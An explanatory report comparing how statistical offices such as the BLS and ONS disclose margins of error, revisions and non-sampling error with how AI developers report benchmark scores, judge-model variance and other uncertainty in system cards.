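# What official statistics practice teaches about disclosing AI model limitations

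## How statistical offices and AI developers report the limits of their figures

Official statistics are figures that public bodies produce under a legal or professional code for anyone to use, such as the unemployment rate, the inflation rate and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces). Nearly all of them are inexact, and the bodies that publish them have had decades to work out how to explain this to the public. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now publish figures on how often their models go wrong. These figures are also inexact, and the practices for explaining their limits are much newer.

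### What surrounds an official figure

Statistical offices are public bodies that produce official statistics. The United States has several: the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts jobs, the Census Bureau runs household surveys, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates GDP. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) does most of this work. The United Nations' 1994 *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* describe impartial publication as a duty to citizens, who are entitled to public information. Under a 2007 UK act, the UK Statistics Authority must publish a code of practice, and its regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, judges official statistics against it.

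The American jobs report includes revisions, gaps and sources of error along with its headline figures. *The Employment Situation* (2026), released by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) on 6 November 2026, reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October and that unemployment stood at 4.1 per cent. Some paragraphs down, the BLS raised its figure for jobs added in August from 133,000 to 186,000 and its figure for September from 29,000 to 60,000, because more employers had sent in their payroll reports and it had recalculated its seasonal factors. In the tables of job counts, September and October are marked "p" for preliminary. The household table has only dashes for October 2025, with a footnote explaining that a government shutdown had stopped the survey. The release ends with answers to frequently asked questions and a technical note on its two surveys, their definitions and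 their sources of error.

Statistical offices also publish quality reports and revision policies separately from the release. A quality report describes how an office makes a set of statistics and how far to trust them. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a new format for these reports, and its *Quality and methods guides* requires every regular set of statistics to have a guide covering what the figures include and leave out, where the data come from, their strengths and limitations, and any changes that make one year hard to compare with another. A revision policy tells readers in advance when and why an office will change figures it has already published. The ONS publishes one, and so do much smaller producers. In its *Statement on Revision Policy* (2019), the Cabinet Office undertakes to make any revision to its own statistics visible to users. Statisticians use "revision" for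 a planned change that follows from better information or methods, and "correction" for fixing a mistake.

### What an AI developer publishes

An AI model's error rate is the share of a set of cases on which its output is wrong by some stated standard. If a model answers 1,000 test questions and graders mark 80 wrong, its error rate on that test is 8 per cent. Developers often measure error rates before release. University groups, commercial testing firms and government institutes also run tests, and a hospital or bank that uses a model may check it on its own cases.

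Much of this testing relies on AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models. Statisticians use the word differently. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*, a benchmark revision is the yearly correction of the survey-based job count to a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance tax records. The benchmark is the count from tax records, the better of the two figures.

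AI developers report their results mainly in system cards, which cover a model's test results, risks and known limits at release. A typical system card describes the model and its intended uses, then gives benchmark scores and the results of safety tests, such as how often the model helps with dangerous requests, invents facts or misleads users. It usually also describes the safeguards the developer has added and the reasoning behind the decision to release the model. Some system cards are more than a hundred pages long. They have no common template, so each developer largely decides which tests to report and how much to explain about each. The ONS, by contrast, prescribes the sections of its quality guides and supplies some of the sentences.

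### Estimates and the ways they go wrong

An estimate is a figure for an unknown quantity, worked out from incomplete information. The target population is the full set of people, firms or uses that the estimate should describe.

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults and 600 of them, or 6 per cent, are looking for work, but nobody knows this figure. To estimate it for the target population of 10,000, a statistician picks 500 adults at random, finds 24 who are looking for work, and publishes an estimate of 4.8 per cent. Another random 500 might have included 36 job-seekers, giving an estimate of 7.2 per cent. Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the true value that arises only because a random part of the population was observed. Larger samples reduce it, and a statistician can calculate its likely size from the sample itself.

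If some of the job-seekers are embarrassed and tell the interviewer that they have work, the estimate will be too low, even if the statistician questions all 10,000 adults. This is non-sampling error, which covers every reason an estimate may differ from the true figure except the chance selection of the sample. The Office for National Statistics lists people interviewers cannot reach, refusals, inaccurate answers and processing mistakes, and warns that such errors are usually very difficult to quantify.

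Sampling and non-sampling error are easy to confuse. In a lesson for the public, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes a fictional Janet, who asks 100 women their height and gets an average of 70 inches, against a national average of 63.8. The BLS calls the whole 6.2-inch gap sampling error, then reveals that someone typed two of the answers as 95 inches instead of 59. Those two mistakes account for about 0.7 inches of the gap and are non-sampling error by the BLS's own definition. Chance can hardly explain the rest, since the average height of 100 randomly chosen women is seldom more than about half an inch from the true average. Something else must be wrong with Janet's sample or with the answers. She could tell that her figure was off only because she had a better one to compare it with, and even then she could not tell the cause from the size of the gap.

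Statistical offices express sampling error as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. The BLS generally uses a 90 per cent confidence level and gives its monthly job change a margin of about 122,000 either way. October's gain of 165,000 therefore has an interval of roughly 43,000 to 287,000. This interval does not account for non-sampling error.

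### Uncertainty that passes and uncertainty that stays

The traditional division sorts errors by source. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, the economist Charles Manski (2014) proposed sorting them largely by whether waiting for more data will reduce them.

Transitory uncertainty shrinks as data arrive, though this can take years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP a month after the quarter ends, when it still lacks data on about 25 per cent of the economy and fills the gap from past trends. Later revisions can be large. In the magazine Significance, Manski gave the example of the second quarter of 2015, for which the bureau reported annual growth of 2.3 per cent in July and 3.7 per cent in August. Government economists whom Manski cites compared each of the bureau's first three estimates for 1983 to 2009 with the latest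 available figure. All three were off by about 1.3 percentage points on average, so two more months of data had not made the estimate more accurate.

Permanent uncertainty does not shrink, because the missing information never comes in. Sampling error is permanent because the BLS will not go back and question the people it left out of its sample. Refusal to answer also causes permanent uncertainty. Between 2002 and 2012, in the survey behind the official American income figures, 7 to 9 per cent of sampled households gave no income data, and 41 to 47 per cent of those interviewed gave incomplete data. The Census Bureau fills such gaps with answers from similar households. It uses the same approach in a housing survey, where it has admitted that it does not know how close these answers are to the real ones.

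Conceptual uncertainty concerns what a figure means. To count as unemployed in the United States, a person without a job must be available for work and, unless expecting recall from a layoff, must have actively looked for work in the past four weeks. In October 2026, 7.1 million people met this definition. Another 6.0 million wanted a job but had not been looking, or could not have started one. Counting them as unemployed would raise the rate from 4.1 per cent to about 7.4, even though nobody's survey answers had changed. Manski's main example is seasonal adjustment, the removal of swings that recur every year, such as school-leavers looking for work in June. Several methods are defensible, and there is no agreed theory for choosing among them. The choice matters because the adjustments are large. The economist Jonathan Wright, whom Manski quotes, put the average gap between adjusted and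 unadjusted monthly job changes at 660,000, four times October's headline gain.

Mazzi, Mitchell and Carausu (2021), in *Measuring and Communicating the Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, compared the two schemes and saw a practical advantage in Manski's. An office that keeps its old figures can measure transitory uncertainty from how much it revised them, but it has no such record for permanent and conceptual uncertainty.

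### The complaint about single figures

Manski drew the distinctions to criticize statistical offices, which he argued mostly publish single figures with no measure of error. In their technical papers, the offices acknowledge that the figures may be wrong but seldom estimate by how much, and they hardly mention possible errors in news releases. Readers then either take the figure as exact or guess at the error. He called the offices' habit "incredible certitude", meaning certainty that nobody should believe.

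The Census Bureau argued that it could not supply a standard error (the usual measure of sampling error, from which offices build confidence intervals) for every combination of its income figures that a user might want, because it could not foresee them all. Manski replied that this did not excuse omitting standard errors for the few figures in the bureau's own news releases. The bureau's announcement of new home sales for March 2014 did what he asked, opening with a fall of 14.5 per cent "(±12.9%)" in the running text.

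The complaint fits some figures better than others. For American jobs it is now mainly about prominence, because the BLS publishes its margin of error of 122,000, but in the frequently asked questions and the technical note, far below the headline. For GDP, offices often publish no margin at all. The ONS stated in 2019 that no statistical office in the G7, itself included, published a measure of sampling or non-sampling error for GDP. According to Mazzi and colleagues, the ONS's reason was that GDP combines many sources, some of which are not random samples, so no standard formula gives the error. Manski thought that offices could still indicate the uncertainty, and he pointed to the Bank of England, whose charts of British growth show a shaded band around past years to allow for future revisions.

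### Why compare the two, and on what terms

Statisticians have begun to make a similar complaint about AI. *AI is Statistics* (2026), from Britain's Royal Statistical Society, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are statistical models because they find patterns in text and use them to predict the next word. It warns that a single accuracy figure can mislead if nothing indicates how uncertain it is or how well it holds up in other conditions. Its main example is live facial recognition, where some performance claims give no information about the sample, the confidence interval or the results for different demographic groups. It also objects to checking models only once, before deployment, because they keep changing afterwards. It recommends, among other things, a common statistical framework for all regulators that judge AI systems.

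The UK Statistics Authority maintains in its *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) that the code's three core principles, trustworthiness, quality and value, can serve any organisation that publishes data, including companies. Producers outside government can sign up voluntarily, but the detailed standards bind only official producers.

Neither argument establishes that the conventions themselves apply to AI. A language model may well be a statistical model, but a survey's margin of error works because of how the office drew its sample, and nothing about a model's inner workings makes a set of test questions a random sample of anything. Few developers would dispute a principle in the code such as being open about quality. The practices that carry it out are harder to apply to AI because they were developed for particular surveys and tax records. A convention can move to AI only if whatever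 it relies on exists there too.

The test for that has four conditions, which were devised for this report by asking what the statistical conventions rely on. Neither the code nor the Royal Statistical Society sets them out in this form.

1. There is a defined target. Until someone has fixed what a figure should cover, nobody can tell which groups are missing from it or what its margin of error is a margin around.
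2. A better source exists to check against later. The BLS learns how far its survey was out when the tax records come in, and without such a source a revision would only replace one guess with another.
3. The producer has no stake in the figure. Outsiders can rarely verify what a producer tells them about its own errors, so they have to be able to assume that it gains nothing by playing them down.
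4. The thing measured does not change or react to being measured. The number of Americans in work in October 2026 will stay the same however often the BLS recalculates it, while a developer can alter a model the week after testing it, or train it on tasks much like those in the test.

GDP cannot be checked against a count from tax records. Statisticians calculate it by three methods that should agree but in practice do not. Official figures can also be less accurate when the stakes are high. In 2010, the European Commission reported that political pressure had interfered with producing accurate figures for Greek public finances.

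## Margins of error from sampling

The BLS calculates its margin of error of 122,000 jobs from the sample itself, which it can do because it selects employers mostly at random.

### From a random sample to an interval

In the earlier example of a town of 10,000 adults, 6 per cent of whom are looking for work, a random sample of 500 gave an estimate of 4.8 per cent. The statistician knows only the estimate. To judge how far off it may be, the statistician needs to know how much such estimates vary from one random sample of 500 to the next.

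Each person in the sample counts as 1 if looking for work and 0 if not. If the true share is p, the variance of one answer (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The statistician does not know p, so uses the estimate in its place, which gives a standard error of √(0.048 × 0.952 / 500), or about 0.96 percentage points. Estimates from samples of this size roughly follow a bell curve around the true value, and about 90 per cent of them fall within 1.645 standard errors of it. The 90 per cent confidence interval is therefore 4.8 plus or minus 1.6, or 3.2 to 6.4 per cent, which contains the true value of 6 per cent. The sample with 36 job-seekers gives an interval of 5.3 to 9.1 per cent, which also contains it. A sample with only 20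 job-seekers would give 2.6 to 5.4 per cent, which does not. About one sample in ten gives an interval that does not contain the true value, and the statistician cannot tell whether this sample is one of them.

The formula implies that halving the standard error takes four times as many people. The size of the town hardly matters, so 500 random people from a country of ten million would give nearly the same margin.

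The monthly jobs survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which account for about 26 per cent of all payroll jobs. Employers vary widely in size, so the BLS needs a longer formula based on the same logic. A margin of error of 122,000 jobs at the 90 per cent confidence level implies a standard error of about 74,000.

### The jobs report of 4 December 2026

On 4 December the BLS estimated that American employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls in November than in October. The margin of error is 122,000, so the interval runs from a loss of about 128,000 jobs to a gain of about 116,000. That margin comes from the BLS's technical note of February 2026. *Employment by industry, monthly changes, with confidence intervals*, also from the BLS, gives a newer figure of 122,300 for September.

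Nobody can tell from this estimate whether employment rose or fell, because it is less than a tenth of a standard error from zero. The survey would have been almost exactly as likely to produce the same figure if employers had added 6,000 jobs. Even much larger losses can be ambiguous. The FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis discussed a reported loss of 92,000 jobs, for which the 90 per cent interval ran from a loss of 214,000 to a gain of 30,300.

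The BLS chooses its verbs according to the margin of error. It wrote that employment "rose" by 165,000 in October 2026, a change larger than the margin. BLS's *The Employment Situation -- December 2025* (2026) describes a gain of 50,000 as "changed little". The bureau called employment "essentially unchanged" in November 2026 and found little or no change in any major industry, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

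The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) words its reports of changes in the unemployment rate according to whether they are statistically significant, as its *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* explains. In September 2025 the rate rose from 4.3 to 4.4 per cent. The unrounded change was 0.12 percentage points, but it needed to reach 0.21 points to be statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to sampling chance at the 90 per cent level. The BLS therefore wrote that the rate had "changed little". Only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 passed this test. The bureau publishes the threshold for each figure in monthly tables, so readers can check the wording against the numbers.

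Much of the press reported a loss. Headlines included CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) and, above an Associated Press story, PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Revell's *US economy unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), on the Fox Business site, said employers shed jobs "across the workforce", although the BLS had found almost no change in any major industry. These accounts give the estimate correctly but omit its margin of error. CBS also read the figure as a sign that employers might be starting to slow hiring, which a change of 6,000 cannot support. The estimate was also weaker evidence of a surprise than the headlines suggested, because the gain of about 90,000 that forecasters had expected lies inside the interval.

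Economists were more careful with the payroll number. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, called the drop in payrolls "month-to-month noise". Berger was less strict with good news, rating a 0.11-point fall in the unemployment rate "very good", though that is about half the change the BLS had required in September 2025. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) warned that later revisions alone could turn November's figure positive, and advised readers to look at the trend.

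Looking at the trend helps because the margin grows more slowly than the period. These are the BLS figures for total employment up to September 2026, as first published:

| Period | Change in jobs | Margin (90%) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | +29,000 | ±122,300 | −93,300 to +151,300 |
| 3 months | +152,000 | ±168,900 | −16,900 to +320,900 |
| 6 months | +394,000 | ±215,200 | +178,800 to +609,200 |
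| 12 months | +496,000 | ±280,800 | +215,200 to +776,800 |

A reader in October could say with some confidence that employment had risen since March, but not whether it had risen in September or even over the summer. The margin of error for a twelve-month change is only 2.3 times the margin for a one-month change. The gain over the year averaged about 41,000 jobs a month, plus or minus 23,000.

### The same arithmetic for an AI benchmark

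If a model answers 85 per cent of the 500 questions in an AI benchmark correctly, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or 1.6 percentage points. AI researchers mostly use a 95 per cent confidence level, which means multiplying the standard error by 1.96 to get a margin of plus or minus 3.1 points. At the 90 per cent level that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses, the margin would be plus or minus 2.6 points, so a margin is hard to interpret without its confidence level.

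Now suppose a rival model scores 82 per cent. If the two models answered separate sets of 500 questions, the margin on the difference would be about 4.6 points, and the lead of 3 points could easily be due to chance. If they answered the same 500 questions, the difference comes only from questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the leader alone was right on 35 questions and the rival alone on 20, the lead is still 3 points, but the margin falls to about 2.9, slightly less than the lead. Readers cannot work out this smaller margin from the two models' separate intervals, because it depends on question-by-question results.

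The formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If a tester gives a customer-service model 300 independent requests and finds no serious failure, p is zero and so is the standard error, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails seriously. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a proposed reporting standard for AI tools that write software, recommends the Wilson score interval for pass/fail results because the ordinary calculation performs badly near 0 and 100 per cent.

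The upper limit on a model's failure rate can also be calculated directly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 4.9 per cent for a failure rate of 1 per cent and 74 per cent for a rate of 0.1 per cent, so a model that fails once in a thousand requests would pass such a test about three times out of four. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a test with no failures would have only a 5 per cent chance, here just under 1 per cent. It is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. The Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions, gives a slightly higher limit of about 1.3 per cent.

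At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 failures daily. The test cannot rule out either that number or zero. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure.

### Where AI tests depart from a random sample

This depends on how the statistician picked the 500 people, and AI developers seldom pick test questions that way. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes AI benchmarks as built from "convenience samples of existing data", meaning whatever questions were available. In one of its examples, a model scores 95 per cent on medical questions from textbooks, but the questions in a clinic are messier and more ambiguous. Adding ten thousand textbook questions would narrow the interval around 95 per cent but would not bring it closer to the model's accuracy in the clinic.

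Official statistics do not fully meet the formula's assumption of random sampling either. The BLS does not use a random sample for government or rail jobs, a small part of the economy, so it describes its margin of error for total employment as an approximation. By contrast, most AI benchmarks contain no randomly sampled questions.

The formula also assumes that answers are independent. Test questions often come in groups that share a passage, a table or a template, and a model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Suppose the 500 questions covered 100 passages, with five questions on each. If the model always got all five right or all five wrong, the tester would effectively have only 100 observations, and the margin would be 7 points instead of 3. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers in a group, the margin would be about 4.6 points. Statistical offices have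 long had to account for correlated answers. The BLS interviews the same households several times and allows for that when it calculates standard errors for unemployment.

The statistician in the town example assumed that a person looking for work would give the same answer if asked twice. A language model may give different answers because it often chooses its words partly at random, so it may write a working program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. Ortin cites an experiment on 829 programming problems in which ChatGPT's code varied substantially between attempts, and setting the randomness to zero did not guarantee identical results.

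Two models with the same score can differ in how consistently they answer each question. One may always answer the same 83 questions out of 100 correctly and always fail the other 17, while the other has an 83 per cent chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question, for 22 language models on three AI benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as AI 800-3. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares two sets of tasks on which models averaged roughly 83 per cent. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On a logic exercise, they were less consistent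 on each question, and their results differed less between questions.

Testers can narrow the interval by spending their money on more questions, whereas asking a consistent model the same question ten times yields almost nothing new. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80 per cent of the variance in the average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With the same budget, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spreading the calls over more questions and then over different wordings of the prompt.

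Many tests also use another AI model to judge whether an answer is safe or correct. Messing examined 141 safety test items with three such judges and attributed 73 per cent of the variance to the judges and to their disagreements over particular items and prompts. Adding questions narrows the usual interval but does not reduce the variance that comes from the choice of judge. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than ones that allowed for such choices. At that rate, a margin of plus or minus 3 points should have been between about 6 and 10.

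### Accuracy on the AI benchmark and accuracy beyond it

The right margin of error for the 85 per cent also depends on which kind of accuracy the figure describes. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the larger universe of similar questions).

Benchmark accuracy resembles a census, because the model has answered every question in the benchmark. The only uncertainty is whether it would answer differently next time, so if its answers never change, 85 per cent is exact. Generalized accuracy resembles a survey, because the 500 questions stand in for many others that could have been written. The simple formula gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on the benchmark while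 the evidence that it is better at such questions in general remains weak. Someone who reports "85 per cent, plus or minus 3" is describing generalized accuracy, perhaps without realizing it.

Keller and colleagues also tried a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages, but they depend on further assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

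Their approach makes the assumption about a wider universe of questions explicit, but it cannot establish what that universe contains. The BLS can compare its sample with the tax records, but no one has a list of all the questions similar to those in an AI benchmark. The most natural interpretation of the universe is all the questions that the same authors would have written by the same method, which is a much narrower group than the questions a customer will ask.

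### Defining the target population

For a narrow system, the target population can be concrete. An employer that screens CVs with AI could choose all 20,000 applications it received in 2026, which are on file. It could draw 400 at random and have recruiters assess them without seeing the tool's verdicts. If the recruiters disagreed with the tool on 40, the disagreement rate would be 10 per cent, plus or minus about 3 points, and the margin would mean the same as it does in the town. Applications for the same vacancy might form clusters, but the employer could allow for that.

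Survey methods can reduce the labelling needed for such a check. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation* (2024) applies them to image classifiers. Testers predict where the classifier is likely to go wrong, group the images accordingly, and sample most heavily from the groups where results vary most. They then need fewer labelled images for the same precision.

Even for a system with a narrow task, a small margin of error can mislead. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed an experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified candidates whose names signalled different races and genders. They compared how often white men and Black men made the top 50. Under a common rule of thumb, selection is discriminatory if one group's rate is less than 80 per cent of the other's, and 55.4 per cent of the rankings failed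 that test, with a 95 per cent interval of 54.1 to 56.7. They then lowered the threshold to two-thirds, the point at which a gap between two groups becomes statistically significant with 50 places to fill. The failure rate fell to 20.7 per cent, with an interval of 19.7 to 21.8. The margin of error was about 1 percentage point in each case, but changing the threshold changed the failure rate by almost 35 points. The researchers had also assigned the names to the CVs, so neither interval applies to any real employer's applicants.

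A margin of error is harder to calculate for a general chatbot, whose users can type anything. A random sample needs a procedure that gives each prompt a known chance of selection, and nobody can apply one to prompts that people have not yet written. The practically unlimited number of possible prompts is not itself an obstacle, since the size of a population hardly affects the margin.

The BLS avoids the same problem by measuring the past. Its payroll figure for a month covers the pay period that includes the 12th, and the BLS does not claim that it describes the following month. A developer could similarly draw a random sample of the conversations its chatbot had in a given week. If it also decided whether to count conversations, prompts or users, the result would have a proper margin of error for that week. The developer would still need people or models to judge the answers, and user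 privacy might limit what they could read. Only the developer holds the records, so outsiders could not repeat the measurement without its help.

Using last week's rate to predict next week's also requires assuming that the rate won't change much, even though users find new purposes for a chatbot and the developer updates it. That is still a much weaker assumption than the one needed to predict everyday performance from exam questions. Researchers at Princeton, who ran more than 500 tests on 14 leading models, told NIST that a growing number of field reports describe a gap between AI benchmark scores and results in deployment.

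### How often AI results carry an interval

Many published AI results lack even a simple margin of error. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of bias in hiring algorithms and found that 21 of 28 reports of results gave only single figures. Four gave a measure of variability for every result, but only one of these used confidence intervals. The other three gave a measure for only some results. Two of them used confidence intervals, and the third did not specify the kind of measure.

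Few AI benchmarks for language models publish margins of error. In a survey of ten, Messing named two, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, that publish intervals for the uncertainty from the choice of test items. Both compare models' answers with one another. None of the ten measured how much the wording of the prompt added to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, publishes a margin of error for each major industry over four different periods.

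In system cards, each developer decides whether to print a margin and which sources of variation it covers. Ortin's standard would require an interval for every main result, along with its confidence level and the number of runs. Without an interval, a reader can still calculate the simple margin from the score and the number of questions, using the town's formula. Whether that margin is wide enough depends on the number of runs, the grouping of the questions and the choice of judge, which a reader can learn only from the developer.

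## Errors that a margin of error leaves out

The BLS's margin of 122,000 jobs covers only sampling error. It would be the right margin for the whole estimate if the sample could include any employer in the country, every sampled employer replied and every reply were correct. Survey statisticians deal with the remaining errors by listing what can go wrong at each stage of a survey, an approach they call total survey error. The main categories are coverage, non-response, measurement, processing and modelling.

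### How the payroll survey goes wrong

Coverage error arises when the list from which an office draws its sample leaves out part of the target population. The BLS draws employers from unemployment insurance records, and a new business cannot enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee (Decker 2026, *Measuring Payroll Employment*). Leaving out new businesses makes job growth look too low. Businesses that close cause a different problem, because they stop replying and the BLS cannot tell them from open businesses that haven't replied.

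The BLS handles both problems by calculating job growth only from employers that reported in both months, then applying that rate to all employers, including those that have stopped replying. Suppose the sampled firms had 1,000 jobs last month. Firms with 20 of those jobs have stopped replying, and the other 980 jobs have become 985, a rise of about 0.5 per cent. The BLS applies that rise to all 1,000 and gets 1,005. If the firms that stopped replying have closed, about 20 of those 1,005 jobs no longer exist. The BLS deliberately counts them to stand for jobs at new firms that the survey cannot include.

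New businesses usually create more jobs than closing ones destroy, so in the second step the BLS adds a forecast of the difference. It makes this forecast with a statistical model that uses about five years of tax records and, since the January 2026 figures, the current month's survey. The forecast is small compared with total employment, but so is the headline figure, which is the monthly change in employment. Decker calculates that the forecast accounted for more than 70 per cent of the private job gains that the BLS published for the year to March 2025.

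Non-response error arises when the employers that reply differ from those that do not. According to the Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026), just above 55 per cent of employers have reported when the BLS publishes its first estimate for a month, and more than 93 per cent by the third. These appear to be what Decker calls collection rates, which count only employers that take part. The final collection rate is almost certain to be high, because the calculation leaves out employers that refuse at the outset or go several months without replying. The response rate, which counts every employer the BLS selected apart from known closures, is lower, and Decker describes a marked decline in it.

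Missing replies do not bias the estimate if the employers who do not reply are hiring at the same pace as the others. But suppose they have 40 per cent of private jobs and their payrolls grew by 0.1 percentage points less than everyone else's. An estimate based on the others would be too high by 0.04 per cent of about 135 million private jobs, or 54,000. That is nearly half the published margin. Doubling the sample would not reduce the error, because the same share of the added employers would not reply.

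Measurement error occurs when employers reply with wrong answers. When BLS staff compared replies with tax records, they traced the discrepancies to differences in timing, inconsistent reporting by employers, and estimates used to fill gaps in the tax records. Processing error covers mistakes made after the answers arrive, such as the two mistyped heights in the BLS's story about Janet. The forecast for new businesses introduces modelling error whenever the past five years are a poor guide to the present.

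In its technical note, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts a number on sampling error and describes most other errors in words. A single sentence lists missing part of the population, failing to get information from everyone in the sample, respondents who cannot or will not answer correctly, and mistakes in collecting or processing the data. The bureau says more about new businesses, which it calls a major source of error. It explains that leaving them out understates job growth, and it outlines both steps of the correction. Its only number for all the errors together is the average yearly gap between its March job count and the tax records, 0.2 per cent, which it calls a "rough proxy for total survey error". There is no better count to compare the unemployment rate with, so the bureau describes that rate's non-sampling errors only in words.

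The BLS does not rank the errors it lists, but Decker's figures help to do so. In 2009, 2010 and 2012, when the gap was large, the forecast for new and closing businesses caused an average of 82 per cent of it. In 2022, 2024 and 2025, the forecast's share was 34 per cent, and most of the rest came from employers that did not reply or reported wrongly. These employer errors have recently mattered more than the forecast error, but the BLS gives them one sentence and explains the forecast error at length.

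### Total evaluation error

AI tests go wrong at much the same stages.

| Stage | Payroll survey | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The sample has no new businesses | The test has no questions of a kind that users ask |
| Non-response | Employers reply late or never | The model refuses, or its answer breaks off |
| Measurement | Employers report wrong figures | The scorer marks a good answer as bad |
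| Processing | Someone mistypes a figure | The tester runs the test with the wrong settings |
| Modelling | The forecast for new businesses is off | The tester's statistical model of question difficulty is off |

The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a processing error. OpenAI had set up a group of health tests wrongly and revised the scores nineteen days after publishing them.

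Messing, whose work on variance in AI test scores appears in the previous section, calls the AI version of total survey error "total evaluation error". Much of it concerns judge models, which are AI models that score other models' answers. A judge receives the question, the answer and written scoring instructions, and returns a verdict. Testers rely on judges because many answers, such as a reply about self-harm, can't be checked against an answer key, and human readers are slow and expensive.

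Messing's formula adds up the ways in which a score could have come out differently. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is:

variance of the score = Q/N + W/V + J/M + A/(N × M) + B/(V × M) + E/(N × V × M × R)

N is the number of questions, V the number of wordings the tester tries, M the number of judges and R the number of runs. Q, W and J measure how much results vary across questions, wordings and judges, respectively. A measures how much judges disagree about particular answers, B measures how differently they react to particular wordings, and E is the remaining random variation.

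Adding questions shrinks only the terms divided by N, so J/M and W/V stay the same. The usual interval treats all the variation as if more questions would reduce it. The model that scored 85 per cent on 500 questions had a usual margin of plus or minus 3.1 points. If verdicts differ from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin with one judge should be about 6.7 points. With 5,000 questions, the usual margin falls to 1.0 point but the correct one falls only to 6.0, so the usual margin goes from about half the correct size to a sixth of it. Three judges on the original 500 questions would give a margin of about 4.6 points with less than a third as many verdicts as one judge on 5,000 questions.

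Messing observed this in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Three judges scored 4,676 of these contests under five wordings each. Messing then drew samples of different sizes, using one judge and one wording at a time, and checked how often the usual 95 per cent interval contained the average over all fifteen combinations. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 contests. With 2,000, only 78 per cent contained the average, because the larger samples had narrowed the intervals around one judge's scores under one wording.

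The 141 safety items that Messing gave to three judges came from AILuminate, a test published by the industry consortium MLCommons, which also paid for Messing's work. They were four models' answers to 36 of its prompts, after Messing had dropped three refusals. (Dropping refusals is itself a form of non-response.) The variance in the average score breaks down as follows:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
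| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Answers within a category differ | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to particular wordings | 12.4% |
| The wording itself | under 0.5% |

The usual standard error reflects little of this, which is why it was far too small in Messing's tests. Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges vary, but when Messing repeated the calculation without each judge in turn, the combined share of the three judge-related sources stayed between 68 and 83 per cent.

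The multiple-choice test MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. The choice among four wordings of the question explained only 2.7 per cent of the variance. Messing also tried a fifth wording, without the instruction to answer with a letter. Many answers then ran on until the system cut them off, and marking them wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70 per cent. Messing excluded that wording because it changed the task. The framework therefore depends on the tester deciding which versions of a test count as the same test, much as a statistical office has to decide whether two versions of a question are equivalent.

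Published intervals for AI scores can be narrower still. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of models working at a computer's command line, has intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. By those intervals, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models are clearly different. When Messing also included the variation between tasks and between the software set-ups in which the models run, none of the 16 pairs was clearly different.

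The formula doesn't measure whether the judges are right. If all three judges pass the same dangerous reply, their agreement makes the interval narrower. Even Messing's check on Chatbot Arena compared the intervals with the average judge. Averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0 to 72.5 per cent, so some of what it removed was error, but the verdicts still differed from the human votes in more than a quarter of the contests.

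The formula also doesn't account for whether the test measures the right thing. Messing gives the example of a test for toxic language that contains no coded hate speech, which would give precise but incomplete results. Survey statisticians would call this coverage error, and they look for it by comparing the sample with a better list. For judges, the equivalent of that list is a set of answers that people have labelled carefully. People have to produce those labels separately, and the labels contain errors too.

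### Test answers in the training data

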